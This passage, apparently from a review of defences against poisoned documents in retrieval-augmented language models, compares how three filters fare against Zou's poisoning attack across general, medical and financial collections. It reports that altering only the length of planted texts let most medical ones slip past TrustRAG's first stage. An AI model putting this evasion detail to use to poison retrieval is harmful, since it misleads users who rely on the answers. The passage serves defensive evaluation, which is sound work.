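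TrustRAG's lead is less secure than it appears in the table, because the attacks were existing ones that had not been adapted to it. In a newer comparison, Kumar and Sahaym ran ten defences on the same retrieved documents and measured how many clean documents each removed. The next table shows results for three of them against Zou's attack. For TrustRAG, it covers only the first stage, which groups documents by similarity, and for ReliabilityRAG, only the part that looks for contradictions. The third, RAGDefender, also filters by similarity. Each pair gives the share of poisoned documents missed, then the share of clean documents removed.

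| Defence | Natural Questions | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 14.9% | 0% / 1.4% | 0.9% / 66.5% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 0% / 5.5% | 8.1% / 11.9% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check | 93.5% / 45.8% | 100% / 18.5% | 96.1% / 53.2% |

ReliabilityRAG's poor result was predictable. The test planted five agreeing documents for each question and retrieved ten documents, so planted documents could make up half of the results, well above the one-fifth that ReliabilityRAG's theorem allows.

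TrustRAG's first stage caught nearly all the poisoned texts, but its miss rate on the medical ones rose from 0% to 82.7% when only their length changed. The comparison did not include TrustRAG's second stage, which uses the model's own knowledge and might have caught some of the texts the first stage missed.

The subject of the collection also mattered. With the same settings, TrustRAG's first stage removed 1.4% of clean medical documents but two-thirds of clean financial ones, a loss that a bank could not have predicted from the medical result alone. This supports Thornton's argument that tests should treat subject as a separate variable.
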